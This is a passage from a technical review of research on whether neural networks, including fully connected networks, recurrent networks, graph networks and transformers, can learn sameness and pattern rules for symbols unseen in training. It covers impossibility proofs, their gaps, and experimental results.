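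A second experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. One network turned each picture into ten probabilities, one per digit, and a second network took two of these lists and judged whether the digits matched. The second network trained on 2,400 pairs of digits from 0 to 7 and was then tested on 8 and 9 as well. It did very well on new pictures of familiar digits. On 8 and 9, it did better when the first network had trained for only one round instead of the optimal twelve. A well-trained first network puts nearly all the probability on one digit, so its output is close to a one-hot code. A poorly trained one spreads the probability over several digits, so the codes overlap somewhat, and this overlap helped the second network judge the new digits.

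### Longer patterns and unlimited data

The proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues covers a wider range of rules, but only one-hot inputs. Their tasks consist of labelled templates, such as ABA with label 1 and ABB with label 0. They prove that a fully connected network cannot reach arbitrarily low error on unseen symbols, however many training examples it gets.

The argument again uses a permutation. The input units can be rearranged so that the code for one string of unseen symbols, such as YZY, becomes the code for another, such as YZZ. This need not affect any training string, because no training string uses those units. Training on the rearranged inputs is therefore the same as training on the originals. Rearranging the inputs is also equivalent to rearranging the columns of the network's first table, which started out random. Training is therefore equally likely to produce either table,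 so the two strings receive the same average output.

If this average is a, the average squared errors on the two strings are at least a² and (1 − a)², because the correct answers are 0 and 1. The larger of these is always at least 1/4. A network that always answers 0.5 has a squared error of exactly 1/4 on both strings, so no amount of training reliably improves on a constant guess for strings of unseen symbols. In general, the bound is a quarter of the squared difference between the two labels, so it is 1 for labels of +1 and −1.

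Boix-Adserà and colleagues also analyse a simplified mathematical model of very wide networks, in which the output for a new string depends on how similar it is to each training string. For a fully connected network, this similarity depends only on how many positions hold the same symbol in both strings. YY and YZ don't match any training string in any position, so the model gives them the same output.

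A fully connected network can still represent the rule. With enough units, it can approximate any continuous function, so weights that work on unseen symbols exist, but training from a random start does not reliably find them.

### What the proofs assume

The two sets of proofs share several assumptions, and each of them leaves room for a network to succeed:

- **The critical inputs are untrained.** Even one training word with Y in second place can break the symmetry. The theorems give no estimate of how many such words a network would need.
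- **The starting weights are symmetric.** Random weights from a bell curve satisfy this. Weights from earlier training may not, if that training involved the symbols that are now being tested. The proofs therefore say little about a network with relevant experience, or about an infant.
- **The codes are one-hot or, in some cases, orthogonal.** Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, revisit whether ordinary networks can learn equality, and fully connected networks do succeed under some conditions outside this assumption.
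- **Each position has its own input weights.** Without this, a swap in second position would also affect the first.

The proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues also requires that the templates contain only placeholders and that there are at least as many unseen symbols as positions in the string. A network could use fixed symbols to find the answer, for example if one template always ended in S and the other in T. The theorem therefore does not cover their programming example with "print". The same permutation argument should still work there, because both templates have the same fixed symbols in the same places.

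These conditions are sufficient for failure, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. There is also no theory of why overlapping codes help as much as they do.

### Networks that share weights between positions

Tupper and Shahriari already identified weight sharing as a way to avoid this limitation. Their example was convolutional networks, which apply one small set of weights at every position. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) applies similar reasoning to Marcus's task of copying binary numbers, where a different architecture can use what the digits have in common.

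Brugiapaglia and colleagues nevertheless present a version of their theorem for recurrent networks, which use the same table C for both letters. If u and v are the codes of the two letters, the rating is f(B, Cu, Cv). They conclude that these networks also give YY and YZ the same rating if the codes are orthogonal and there is no penalty on the input weights.

The last step of this proof has a gap. Let S be the table that swaps the codes of Y and Z. The proof shows that C and CS have the same distribution, then replaces the pair (Cu, Cv) with (Cu, CSv). The shared distribution doesn't justify this, because for YY the replacement turns two identical vectors into two different ones. For example, two fair dice have the same distribution, but reading one die twice always gives a match, while reading both gives a match only one time in six. The theorem's general form also allows f to be the squared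 distance between Cu and Cv, in which case YY always scores 0 and YZ scores more than 0, even if C contains only random numbers. The conclusion therefore cannot hold for every learner of this form. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that transformers, which share an embedding table across positions in much the same way, can classify unseen symbols.

Recurrent networks may still fail in practice. Brugiapaglia and colleagues ran the letter experiment with long short-term memory networks, a recurrent design with added parts for retaining information. The networks again failed to generalise with one-hot or random orthogonal codes, and overlapping codes helped much less than before. These results are evidence that training did not find a way to compare the letters, but they do not prove that it never could.

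*Generalization Limits of Graph Neural Networks in Identity Effects Learning* (D'Inverno, Brugiapaglia and Ravanelli, 2023) extends the approach to graph networks, which work on nodes joined by links. A two-letter word becomes two linked nodes, each with the code of one letter. Each node combines its own code with its neighbour's, using one table, G, for its own code and another, H, for the neighbour's. If the letters have codes u and v, the nodes then hold Gu + Hv and Gv + Hu. The theorem again states that orthogonal codes make YY and YZ indistinguishable, but the proof has the same gap, since the two nodes always hold identical values for YY and generally different ones for YZ. D'Inverno and colleagues report that in experiments the networks failed with one-hot and random orthogonal codes, generalised somewhat with codes that had six active places out of 26, and generalised slightly less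 with codes made of random numbers drawn from a bell curve.

D'Inverno and colleagues obtained a more positive result when sameness depended on the graph's shape. Each graph consists of two rings joined by a single link, every node starts with the same value, and the task is to decide whether the rings have equal numbers of nodes. Only the two nodes at the ends of the link have three neighbours. As nodes repeatedly exchange information with their neighbours, the length of each ring affects the value at its linking node, and the two linking nodes end up with the same value only if the rings are equal in length. They prove that some graph network can do this, but not that training will find it.

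In practice, success depended on the network's design. On rings of three to eight nodes, with one length withheld from training, a network that subtracted the values of the two linking nodes classified every test graph correctly, while one that added up the values of all the nodes made some errors. The subtracting network also handled rings of nine nodes, one more than it had seen in training. When the test included rings of ten or eleven nodes, it misclassified some graphs in which both rings were long.

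## When fully connected networks do learn sameness

The impossibility proofs do not cover symbols whose codes overlap. Geiger and colleagues encoded each symbol as a short list of random numbers, so nearly every input unit was active for every symbol. They found that fully connected networks could then learn sameness almost perfectly, even for symbols absent from training.

They attribute the earlier failures to codes that give each symbol or property its own input unit, because a unit that no training item uses stays untrained. Random vectors have no units reserved for a single symbol or property.

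Geiger and colleagues also tried pre-trained vectors. These start out random, and a separate network then learns to sort them by three, five or ten yes-or-no properties, which one can think of as "is blue" or "has four sides". This training adjusts the vectors as well as the network's weights, so the vectors come to carry information about the properties.

### Pairs, sequences and pairs of pairs

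In the basic task, the network received two vectors of ten numbers each and judged whether they were the same. It had one hidden layer of 100 units. Half of its training pairs matched, and it never saw the same pair twice. It did better than chance almost immediately and was close to perfect after more than 1,000 pairs. It learned faster with pre-trained vectors, especially those trained on the most properties. If every pair used new vectors, 1,000 pairs would contain 1,500 different symbols, far more than the 24 letters that Brugiapaglia and colleagues used.

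Such a network can solve the task by subtraction. Each hidden unit outputs its input if the input is positive, and 0 otherwise. If one unit receives a − b and another receives b − a, their outputs add up to the absolute difference between a and b. Twenty hidden units are therefore enough to compute the total difference between two ten-number vectors, and the network can answer "same" when that total is below a threshold.

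Geiger and colleagues prove that no network of this kind classifies every possible pair correctly. Its output changes smoothly with its input, so if it outputs "same" for two identical vectors, it also outputs "same" for two vectors that differ by a tiny amount. For example, if each symbol is a single number, a network with a difference threshold of 0.1 treats 0.30 and 0.35 as the same. This matters little for a finite vocabulary, because a low enough threshold separates all its symbols.

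The second task was to produce ABA sequences, and it used a long short-term memory network instead of a fully connected one. Like the infants, the network received only correct examples. It was trained on all 380 ABA sequences that can be made from 20 symbols, each with a marker at the start and end. In the test, it received one new symbol and had to continue with any different symbol, then the first symbol again, then the end marker.

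Geiger and colleagues avoided the problem Marcus had identified with output units for new symbols by having the network output a vector and taking the symbol with the nearest vector as its answer. The network learned the pattern, but it needed tens of thousands of training examples, while the infants heard 48. In the main results, each symbol was a pair of numbers, or a point on a plane. New points probably fell mostly among the 20 training points, so the network may have needed little more than interpolation to copy them.

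The third task comes from the psychologist David Premack, who suggested that it might require a kind of abstraction that only language makes possible. The input is two pairs, and the answer is "same" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. So AA with BB is "same", as is AB with CD, but AA with BC is "different". A network with one hidden layer needed nearly 100,000 examples to learn this, and one with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000.

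Geiger and colleagues then took a network that had learned only the basic task and used it three times, once on each pair and once to compare the two resulting sets of hidden activities as if they were a new pair of symbols. It scored above chance without any training on pairs of pairs, and was nearly perfect within 2,000 examples. However, the researchers had built the three-step structure by hand.

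The score before further training is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because accuracy was high when the right answer was "different" and low when it was "same". This is likely because the network had learned to answer "same" only when its two inputs were identical. The hidden activities for AA and BB are probably not identical, so the network treats them as different. It had to learn from the additional examples that two matching pairs count as the same.

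| Task | Network | Numbers per symbol | Training needed with random vectors | Effect of pre-trained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | One hidden layer of 100 units | 10 | Upwards of 1,000 pairs | Faster learning |
| ABA sequences | Long short-term memory, 100 units | 2 | Tens of thousands of examples | No clear benefit |
| Pairs of pairs | Two hidden layers of 100 units | 10 | More than 20,000 examples | Upwards of 10,000 examples |
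| Pairs of pairs, after the basic task | Basic network used three times, 50 hidden units | 25 | Up to 2,000 further examples | Slightly faster learning |

These results are averages over 20 runs with the best settings from a wide search. They show what such networks can learn, but an arbitrary choice of settings might not do as well.

### Lazy and rich learning

The number of different symbols a network needs in order to learn sameness depends on how much its hidden layer changes during training, according to *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2025). In lazy learning, the hidden units' responses to inputs barely change from their random start, while in rich learning they change substantially and adapt to the task.

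Their network has one hidden layer, and its output is

output = 1/(γ√d) × the sum over hidden units i of aᵢ × relu(wᵢ · x).

Here x is the two symbols' vectors joined end to end, d is the number of entries in each symbol's vector, and wᵢ holds the weights into unit i. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The readout aᵢ is the weight from unit i to the output. A positive output means "same" and a negative one means "different".

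The number γ controls richness. If γ is tiny, dividing by it magnifies the effect of every change in the weights, so very small changes can fit the training data. The hidden units then barely change, and learning is lazy. Tong and Pehlevan used γ = 0.00001 for the lazy case and γ = 1 for the rich one.

### A solution with four hidden units

Tong and Pehlevan first built a solution by hand. Two hidden units have parallel weights, meaning that they weight both symbols in the same way. One multiplies every entry of both vectors by 1, and the other multiplies them all by −1. The other two units have antiparallel weights, so one multiplies the first vector by 1 and the second by −1, and the other does the reverse. The parallel units have a readout of 1 and the antiparallel units a readout of −r. If the entries of the two vectors add up to s₁ and s₂, then

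output = |s₁ + s₂| − r|s₁ − s₂|.

For a matching pair, s₁ = s₂, so the second term is zero and the output is positive. For a pair of different symbols with sums of 1.2 and 0.5, r = 10 gives 1.7 − 7 = −5.3, which correctly means "different". But if the sums are close, such as 1.0 and 0.9, the output is 1.9 − 1 = 0.9, and the network wrongly classifies the pair as "same".

The chance of getting a different pair right is (2/π) arctan(r). Suppose s₁ − s₂ and s₁ + s₂ are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point. For random symbols, these two numbers are independent and equally spread out, so the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The angle between the horizontal axis and the line from the origin to the point is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0° to 90°, and the network is right when this angle is less than arctan(r). For r = 10, arctan(r) is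 84.3°, so the network is right about 94% of the time (84.3/90). For r = 1, arctan(r) is 45°, so it is right half the time.

Networks that learned from examples had a ratio of only about 1.56, which would give about 64% with four units. They did far better because they had many more units. The network in which Tong and Pehlevan measured the ratio had 1,024. Each unit weights the entries differently, so an accidental match in one sum matters little. For a pair of different symbols, the parallel and antiparallel units respond about equally on average, so even a modestly larger negative readout makes the output negative.

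Training produces these weights because each step adds training pairs to a unit's weights or subtracts them. When a unit with a positive readout is active, training adds matching pairs and subtracts mismatched ones. Both halves of its weights therefore accumulate a similar mixture of symbols. For a unit with a negative readout, the signs are reversed and the two halves become opposites. Tong and Pehlevan prove that parallel and antiparallel weights are the best solution for a simplified network with squared activations, fixed readouts and unlimited data. For the actual network, they rely on an approximate model of training, which agrees with their simulations.

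### How many symbols each regime needs

For rich learning with n training symbols, where n is at least 3, the approximate model predicts a test accuracy of

½ + ½ Φ(√(2(n² − n) / (13(π − 2)))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This gives about 91% for three symbols and 97% for five, and simulations matched it closely. With only two symbols, the positive and negative readouts end up equally large. The network then gets every matching pair right but only half of the others, for an accuracy of 75%.

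The formula does not contain d, and the accuracy of rich networks in the simulations did not depend on d. A person who knows what "same" means is also unaffected by how much detail each object has.

A lazy network cannot form parallel and antiparallel weights, but it can use statistical differences between matching and mismatched pairs. For example, the sum of all the entries has twice the variance for matching pairs. Tong and Pehlevan prove that the error of an infinitely wide lazy network is at most of the order of exp(−n/d²), where n is the number of training symbols and d is the length of the vectors. At worst, n must therefore grow with the square of d, so doubling d could require four times as many symbols. In the simulations, lazy networks often needed hundreds or thousands of symbols.

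To test more directly whether the networks had memorised their training symbols, Tong and Pehlevan added small random changes to each vector, so that even two copies of one symbol differed slightly. They compared the networks with two ideal classifiers, one built on the assumption that every symbol comes from the training set and the other on the assumption that symbols are new. Given enough training symbols, rich networks matched the accuracy of the second classifier, while lazier networks usually levelled off below it.

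### Sameness in images

Tong and Pehlevan then trained the same kind of network on three sets of images:

- **Random patterns.** Each image contained two blocks of random pixels, and the network judged whether the patterns matched, wherever the blocks were. Rich networks needed fewer training patterns than lazy ones to judge new patterns, and larger images did not reduce their accuracy.
- **Pentominoes.** These are shapes made of five squares, and two of them counted as the same if one was a rotation of the other. Rich networks again needed fewer training shapes, although larger images made them somewhat less accurate. Çağlar Gülçehre and Yoshua Bengio, who introduced the task, had found that their fully connected network did no better than chance.
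- **Photographs.** The network judged whether two photographs showed the same class of object, using classes that were absent from its training. It received features from an image network that had already learned from other photographs. Greater richness generally helped, but the richest network did worst, possibly because it fitted individual training images too closely.

In the photograph task, two pictures of different apples count as the same, so a network has to learn which differences to ignore as well as how to compare. For all their experiments, Tong and Pehlevan report each network's best test accuracy at any point in training, so the scores are somewhat optimistic.

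### Why the impossibility proofs do not apply

These successes differ from the proven failures in how the new symbols relate to the training symbols. The overlap between two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is exactly 0 for two different one-hot codes. Two random vectors of length about 1 have an overlap that averages 0 but is typically about 1/√d in size, where d is the number of entries. That is about 0.32 for 10 entries and 0.04 for 512.

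Two new random vectors generally have different overlaps with the training symbols, so the invariance theorem does not apply to them, and training can affect them differently.

In the basic task of Geiger and colleagues, each symbol was a random vector of ten numbers. Ten such vectors are enough to build any other as a weighted sum, and the network saw many more than ten in training. Every new symbol was therefore a weighted sum of training symbols, so Geiger and colleagues seem to overstate the difference when they write that the test pairs have nothing in common with the training pairs except that both consist of vectors of the same size. The network still had to learn to compare the two halves of its input, but it did not have to compare new symbols using untrained weights.

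Tong and Pehlevan's rich networks are a more demanding case. Five training symbols of 512 numbers each span only five of 512 dimensions, so on average about 1% of a new symbol's squared length lies within them. What the network learns is stored in weighted sums of those five symbols, so its response to a new symbol depends only on the symbol's five overlaps with them. The two symbols in a matching pair have identical lists of overlaps, while those in a mismatched pair almost always have different lists, such as 0.05, −0.02, 0.03, −0.06 and 0.01 for one symbol and −0.04, 0.03, 0.01, 0.02 and −0.05 for the other.

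The overlaps get smaller as the vectors get longer, but this shrinks the positive and negative parts of the output alike and leaves its sign unchanged, so the accuracy of a rich network does not depend on d. This holds only if the learned part of the weights outweighs the random starting values, which does not happen in lazy learning.

These networks learn an abstract rule for comparing symbols, but it is limited to the input features they can detect. The theorem still applies to new symbols at right angles to all five training symbols. Such symbols span 507 of the 512 dimensions, but a randomly drawn vector is practically never at exactly right angles to all five. Of the four grades of novelty, these experiments therefore test the one in which new symbols share features with familiar ones.

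Geiger and colleagues emphasise having many active input units, but this is not enough. Networks failed with the random orthogonal codes of Brugiapaglia and colleagues, which also have many active units but do not overlap. It is unclear why networks succeeded only partly with the overlapping codes and 24 training letters, when five symbols can be enough for a rich network. The networks may not have been rich enough, or the training set of 72 words may have been too small.

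Fully connected networks have also succeeded at tasks other than judging pairs. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, report signs of symbolic processing in such networks trained to continue ABA and ABB patterns.

One-hot symbols can also work if a fixed table, shared by both positions, first converts each symbol into a random vector. The word YY then always produces two identical vectors, even if Y is new, and those vectors overlap with the ones the network has learned from. Tong and Pehlevan point out that their task is equivalent to this setup.

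## Proofs that transformers can classify patterns of unseen symbols

The impossibility proofs do not cover transformers, which use the same embedding for a symbol in every position. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer can learn to classify strings of unseen symbols, whatever the patterns, if its training data are plentiful and varied enough. The result covers tasks with a fixed set of labels. Tasks whose answer is itself an unseen symbol are harder for transformers.

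### Template tasks

A template is a string of placeholders and fixed symbols. To turn it into an example, we replace each placeholder with a symbol. Different placeholders must get different symbols, and none may get one of the template's fixed symbols. With Greek letters as placeholders, the template ααβST can produce QQRST. It cannot produce QQQST, which uses Q for both α and β, or QQSST, which uses the fixed symbol S for β.

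A template task consists of several templates, each with a numerical label. Each training example comes from choosing a template at random, filling in its placeholders and attaching its label, possibly with random noise. The templates must be disjoint, meaning that no string matches two of them. For example, αβ and αS are not disjoint, because QS matches both and would have no single correct label.

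A model generalises to unseen symbols if its output is close to the correct label for every string that matches a template, including strings whose symbols never occurred in training. In the same-different task, the template αα has the label +1 and the template αβ has the label −1. To generalise, a model trained on AA, BB, AB and BA must give an output close to +1 for CC and close to −1 for CD.

The two small programs from the first section work in the same way. The training data might include "a=1;b=-1;print(a)" with the label +1 and "c=1;a=-1;print(a)" with the label −1. Both programs print a, so the printed name alone does not determine the label. The model has to find the assignment to the printed name, and then do the same for new programs such as "R=1;A=-1;print(R)".

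Some psychological tests also fit this definition. In relational match-to-sample, a person sees a row of three items and chooses which of two other rows has the same pattern. Three items can form five patterns: all the same, all different, or one of three arrangements with a single matching pair. The correct row can be in either of two positions, and the wrong row can have any of the other four patterns, so the task has 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 templates.

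### The error bound

Let f̂(x) be the trained model's output for a string x. Its error is the distance between this output and the label of the template that x matches. With n training examples, and for any chosen δ, the theorem limits the error as follows:

error ≤ C × (√(log(1/δ)/n) + 1/√ρ).

The chance that the error exceeds this limit is at most δ + e^(−cn). The constants C and c depend on the task and the model's settings.

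Quadrupling the number of examples halves the first term. The second depends on the data diversity, ρ, which is 1 divided by the highest probability, across all templates, that a particular symbol fills one of a template's placeholders. If a template has two placeholders and m symbols are equally likely, each symbol appears with probability 2/m, so ρ = m/2. This gives 13 for 26 letters and 500 for 1,000 symbols.

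More examples made from the same 26 letters therefore reduce only the first term. A large vocabulary does not help much either if some symbols appear much more often than others. For example, if half of all programs contain a variable called x, ρ is at most 2, however many other names there are.

We cannot use the bound to calculate how many examples a particular task needs, because the proof gives no value for C. It is also only an upper limit, so a model may do well on data for which the bound is large.

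### How attention detects equal symbols

For a string of k symbols, we can make a k-by-k table with a 1 wherever two positions hold the same symbol and a 0 elsewhere. For YZY the rows are 101, 010 and 101. For YZZ they are 100, 011 and 011. Renaming the symbols leaves the table unchanged, so ABA has the same table as YZY. If the templates contain only placeholders, the table determines the label.

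Attention gives the model access to this table even when all of its attention weights are random. A transformer has several attention heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism with different weights. In the model that Boix-Adserà and colleagues analyse, every string ends with a special marker, and each head scores how much the marker should attend to each position. The score depends on the embedding of the symbol at that position and on a code for the position itself. Within one head, two copies of Y get similar scores because they have the same embedding, while Y and Z get unrelated scores. The correlations between scores across many heads therefore match the table, apart from a contribution from the position codes.

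Suppose, for simplicity, that each head attends only to the symbol with the highest score and that the position codes barely affect the scores. Of the heads that attend to a letter in YZY, half attend to Y and split their attention between its two copies, and the other half attend to Z. Their average attention to the three positions is then ¼, ½ and ¼. In YZZ, it is ½, ¼ and ¼. These numbers would be the same for any two letters.

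Because position codes are the same in every string, the model can compare strings position by position. Multiplying the shares of YZY and ABA at each position and adding the results gives 0.375. The same calculation for YZY and ABB gives 0.3125, so by this measure YZY is more similar to ABA, although it has no letters in common with either string. The full model's measure of similarity is more complicated, but it can also differ between patterns when the strings have no letters in common.

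### From similarity to the correct label

Training changes only the weights of the output layer, so the result has an exact formula:

f̂(x) = yᵀ(K̂ + λI)⁻¹k(x).

Here y lists the training labels, k(x) lists the similarity of x to each training example, K̂ holds the similarities between training examples, and λ sets the penalty on large weights.

With diverse data, most pairs of training examples have no symbols in common, so their similarity depends only on which templates they came from. A small table, N, can hold one similarity for each pair of templates. In the same-different task, N contains the similarity of AA to BB, of AA to BC and of AB to CD. A new string such as CC has almost the same similarities to the training examples as a training string such as AA does. The model's output for the new string is therefore close to the average label of the training examples from the same template.

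This works only if N is invertible, meaning that no template's row in N is a weighted sum of the others' rows. For a fully connected network, all the entries of N are equal in this task, so matching and mismatched words look the same. For the transformer, Boix-Adserà and colleagues have to prove that N is invertible for every set of disjoint templates, even though its entries have no known simple formula. They expand the attention similarities as a power series, using derivatives up to the tenth order, and find some settings of attention sharpness and position-code strength that meet the required condition. A general property of such series then extends the result to almost all settings.

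The simplified numbers above show how the formula turns a small difference into a confident answer. Suppose that half of n training strings follow ABA, with the label +1, and half follow ABB, with the label −1. The output for a new ABA string is then

0.03125n / (0.03125n + λ).

With 1,000 examples and λ = 1, this is about 0.97.

The same example shows a problem with the published rate. The detailed proof lets λ grow in proportion to n, but the output would then stay a fixed fraction below 1 however large n became, so the stated bound cannot hold for that choice of λ. Letting λ grow more slowly than n avoids this. The remaining steps still show that the error goes to 0 as n and ρ increase, but the second term of the bound becomes C/ρ^(1/4) instead of C/ρ^(1/2), so the guaranteed benefit of extra diversity is smaller.

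### How far the simplified model is from a real one

The transformer in the proof has one layer and is infinitely wide. Its embeddings, attention weights and hidden-layer weights keep their random starting values. Its hidden units use a cosine function because this makes the mathematics tractable, but Boix-Adserà and colleagues conjecture that most other functions would work too.

The frozen embeddings matter most for unseen symbols. If no embedding ever changes, an unseen symbol's vector is as useful as a familiar symbol's, and different symbols keep clearly different vectors. Ordinary training changes the embeddings. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) shows that the vectors of unseen tokens can then become nearly identical in models that use one table for both embedding and unembedding, which makes unseen symbols such as Y and Z hard to distinguish.

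The theorem is still a strong argument against the general claim that networks cannot learn rules for new symbols. In the infinitely wide model, the embeddings of two different symbols have no overlap, so the transformer's success does not depend on features that new symbols share with familiar ones. This lack of overlap is the hardest of the four grades of novelty, and fully connected networks provably fail at it. The shared embedding table does help the transformer, though, and Marcus might reasonably regard it as part of a built-in rule.

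### Experiments on training-set size

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained ordinary two-layer transformers with 16 heads per layer, this time adjusting all the weights. For the task with two small programs, they trained the models on about 10 to 10,000 examples and tested them on variable names absent from training. Test error fell as the training set grew, but good results required very many examples for such a simple task.

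The experiment does not separate the effects of the bound's two terms. For n training examples, the researchers drew the variable names from a vocabulary of n names, so a larger training set also had more diverse names. They also chose the best point in training using a separate set of unseen names, and reported results for the learning rate that generalised best. The results therefore show what a transformer can achieve with good settings, and a typical training run might do worse.

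Further experiments, most of them on telling ABA from ABB, show what makes generalisation easier or harder:

- A learning rate that was too high or too low could hurt performance on new symbols even when the error on the training set was close to zero.
- Several heads worked better than one. Smaller embeddings generally worked better than larger ones, which is surprising given that the theorem assumes infinite width.
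- In tasks with randomly chosen templates, longer templates and a larger choice of placeholders made learning harder. Allowing fixed symbols quickly made it easier, probably because a fixed symbol can identify a template without any comparison.
- Training only the output layer was enough to generalise, as the theorem predicts, but it took more examples and more rounds of training than adjusting all the weights.

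Larger initial attention weights also helped in the last of these experiments. Boix-Adserà and colleagues suggest that this is because larger weights sharpen attention, which puts more emphasis on relations between symbols.

### Adding an equality signal to attention

Since the proof depends on the table of equal symbols, Boix-Adserà and colleagues tried making the table easier for attention to use. Let eᵢ and eⱼ be the vectors at positions i and j. Leaving aside position codes and scaling, an attention head scores the pair as

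eᵢᵀ M eⱼ,

where M is the product of the head's key and query weights. The modification replaces M with M + aI, where I is the identity matrix and a is a single trainable number for each head. The score becomes

eᵢᵀ M eⱼ + a(eᵢ · eⱼ).

The new term is a times the overlap between the two vectors. For random embeddings of length 1, the overlap is 1 when the symbols are the same. When they differ and the vectors have 128 entries, its size is typically about 0.09. With a = 5, a match therefore adds 5 to the score, even if the symbol never appeared in training, while a mismatch usually changes the score by less than 1. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so adding 5 to a position's score multiplies its weight relative to the other positions by about 148.

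An ordinary head can learn the same thing by making M close to a multiple of the identity. But training has to coordinate M's many entries using only the symbols in the training data, whereas the extra number applies to every direction at once, including directions that occur only in new symbols.

The change reduced the data needed by about a factor of ten on several template tasks. One task was to decide whether the first symbol in a string also made up the majority of the remaining symbols. For that task, the researchers also gave each head a second trainable number, which scales an identity matrix added to the product of the value and output weights. This mainly helps with copying symbols.

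The two changes together also slightly improved GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 117 million parameters, when Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained it from scratch on Wikipedia text. The changes added only 288 parameters and lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, from 64.00 to 60.46 on a smaller dataset and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one.

Pre-training may have a similar effect without any change to the design. A pre-trained GPT-2 learned to tell ABA from ABB better than a randomly initialised one. Several of the pre-trained model's attention heads already had unusually large values along the diagonal of a weight matrix, as they would if an identity term had been added. Boix-Adserà and colleagues suggest that this may explain the difference, but they did not test it by removing the diagonals.

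### When training examples share symbols

The proof treats most pairs of training examples as having no symbols in common, although some pairs do. *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (Guan and Bradic, 2026) studies how these accidental overlaps, or collisions, affect the same kind of simplified transformer. It also replaces the squared error with logistic loss, a standard measure for classification. A classifier only has to get the sign of its output right, so a penalty that pulls every output towards 0 by the same fraction does not change its classifications.

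Suppose that two training examples for the same-different task are both mismatched pairs, each made of two different symbols from a vocabulary of m. Once the first pair is fixed, m − 2 symbols remain that it does not use. The second pair avoids a collision if both its symbols come from these, which has probability (m − 2)(m − 3)/(m(m − 1)). The probability of a collision is therefore

1 − (m − 2)(m − 3)/(m(m − 1)) = (4m − 6)/(m(m − 1)).

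For 26 symbols this is 98/650, or about 15%. The probability is lower if either example is a matching pair, because such a pair contains only one symbol.

| Training examples | Probability of a collision | 26 symbols | 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two matching pairs | 1/m | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| A matching and a mismatched pair | 2/m | 7.7% | 0.2% |
| Two mismatched pairs | (4m − 6)/(m(m − 1)) | 15.1% | 0.4% |

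A set of 100 mismatched pairs allows 4,950 comparisons. On average, about 746 of these are collisions if the pairs are drawn from 26 symbols, and about 20 if they are drawn from 1,000. Adding examples without adding symbols does not change the percentage of collisions, so in the theorem a larger dataset does not make up for a small vocabulary.

The diversity measure ρ is m/2 for the whole task, so it does not distinguish between the rows of the table. Guan and Bradic instead draw a graph in which each training example is a point, coloured by template. A line joins two points if their examples use the same symbol in a placeholder, or if one example fills a placeholder with a symbol that is fixed in the other's template.

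### Why the shape of the collisions matters

The trained classifier's score for a new string x is

f̂(x) = (1/λn) × the sum over training examples i of cᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x).

Each training example moves the prediction for x toward its own label, yᵢ. Its influence is greater if it is more similar to x, as measured by K, and if its weight cᵢ is larger. The weights lie between 0 and 1, and are near 0 for examples that the classifier already labels correctly and confidently. Collisions change the similarities between training examples, and therefore the weights.

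Guan and Bradic compare this score with that of an ideal classifier, which treats every pair of examples as if they had no symbols in common. They prove that the two scores differ by at most a quantity B with probability at least

1 − re^(−np/8) − δ,

where r is the number of templates, p is the probability of the rarest one, and δ is a chosen allowance for error. If the ideal classifier gives the correct answer by a margin larger than B, the trained classifier gives it too. The term re^(−np/8) allows for the chance that some template is badly under-represented in the training set. With two equally common templates and 100 examples, it is about 0.4%.

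B depends on where the collisions are. One symbol that appears in many examples links them all, while the same number of collisions scattered over the dataset may have less effect. The effects of collisions can also cancel out. To illustrate, Guan and Bradic fill the placeholders of both ABA and ABB with the same four pairs of letters: (a, b), (a, c), (d, b) and (d, c). They suppose that sharing the first letter raises the similarity by 1 and sharing the second lowers it by 1. The table shows the total change for each comparison.

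| | ABB with a, b | ABB with a, c | ABB with d, b | ABB with d, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA with a, b | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| ABA with a, c | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| ABA with d, b | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ABA with d, c | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Half of the 16 comparisons change, but the changes in every row and column add up to 0, so they cancel out if the examples have equal weights. A simple count of collisions would make this dataset look much worse than it is.

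Guan and Bradic also calculated the bound B for eight small artificial datasets. Three of these had 36 training examples each and the same diversity, ρ = 12. B was 0.0022 for both the dataset with 8 collisions between training examples and the one with 12, because many of the collisions cancelled. It was 0.0011 for the dataset with 3 collisions. In another comparison, B was slightly lower for a dataset of 30 examples with 50 collisions (0.0047) than for one of 12 examples with 3 collisions (0.0056).

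These calculations show that the bound depends on the shape of the graph, but they are not evidence about trained transformers. The researchers assigned the sign and size of each collision's effect by hand and did not measure any model's accuracy. In all eight datasets, the first symbol of each string was fixed and determined the label, so a model could solve the task without comparing symbols.

### Tests of the modified transformer

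In their training experiments, Guan and Bradic compared ordinary transformers with versions that had the extra identity terms. The tasks included telling ABA from ABB and sorting strings into the four patterns AAA, AAB, ABA and ABB. The training sets for these two tasks had between 4 and 4,096 examples, and all the test symbols were unseen.

The modified transformers learned from far fewer examples. The change to the query-key product mattered most for telling ABA from ABB, and combining it with the change to the value-output product worked best. With the query-key change, test error fell towards 0 as the training set grew. The value-output change mattered more when the answer was itself a symbol.

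Part of this advantage may come from how quickly the new identity term can grow. In these experiments, each head's trainable number starts at 0, and the model multiplies it by 100. With a learning rate of 0.0001, an early training step changes the number by about 0.0001 and the identity term by about 0.01. Without the multiplier, the term would need roughly 100 times as many steps to reach the same size. The comparison therefore tests an equality signal that can become strong early in training, and a weaker one might help less.

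The main text states that ordinary transformers can generalise to unseen symbols with a large sample, while the appendix states that they failed across a wide range of widths and sample sizes. Both could be true if success takes several thousand examples, because the experiments that varied model width on these tasks used at most 2,048. The main text also describes one-layer transformers in which only the output layer learns, as in the theory, but the appendix lists two layers and does not mention frozen weights. If the appendix is right, the experiments show that the identity terms help transformers outside the simplified setting, but do not directly test the collision theory. A direct test would keep the number of examples and the diversity fixed, change only the shape of the collision graph, and measure accuracy on unseen symbols.

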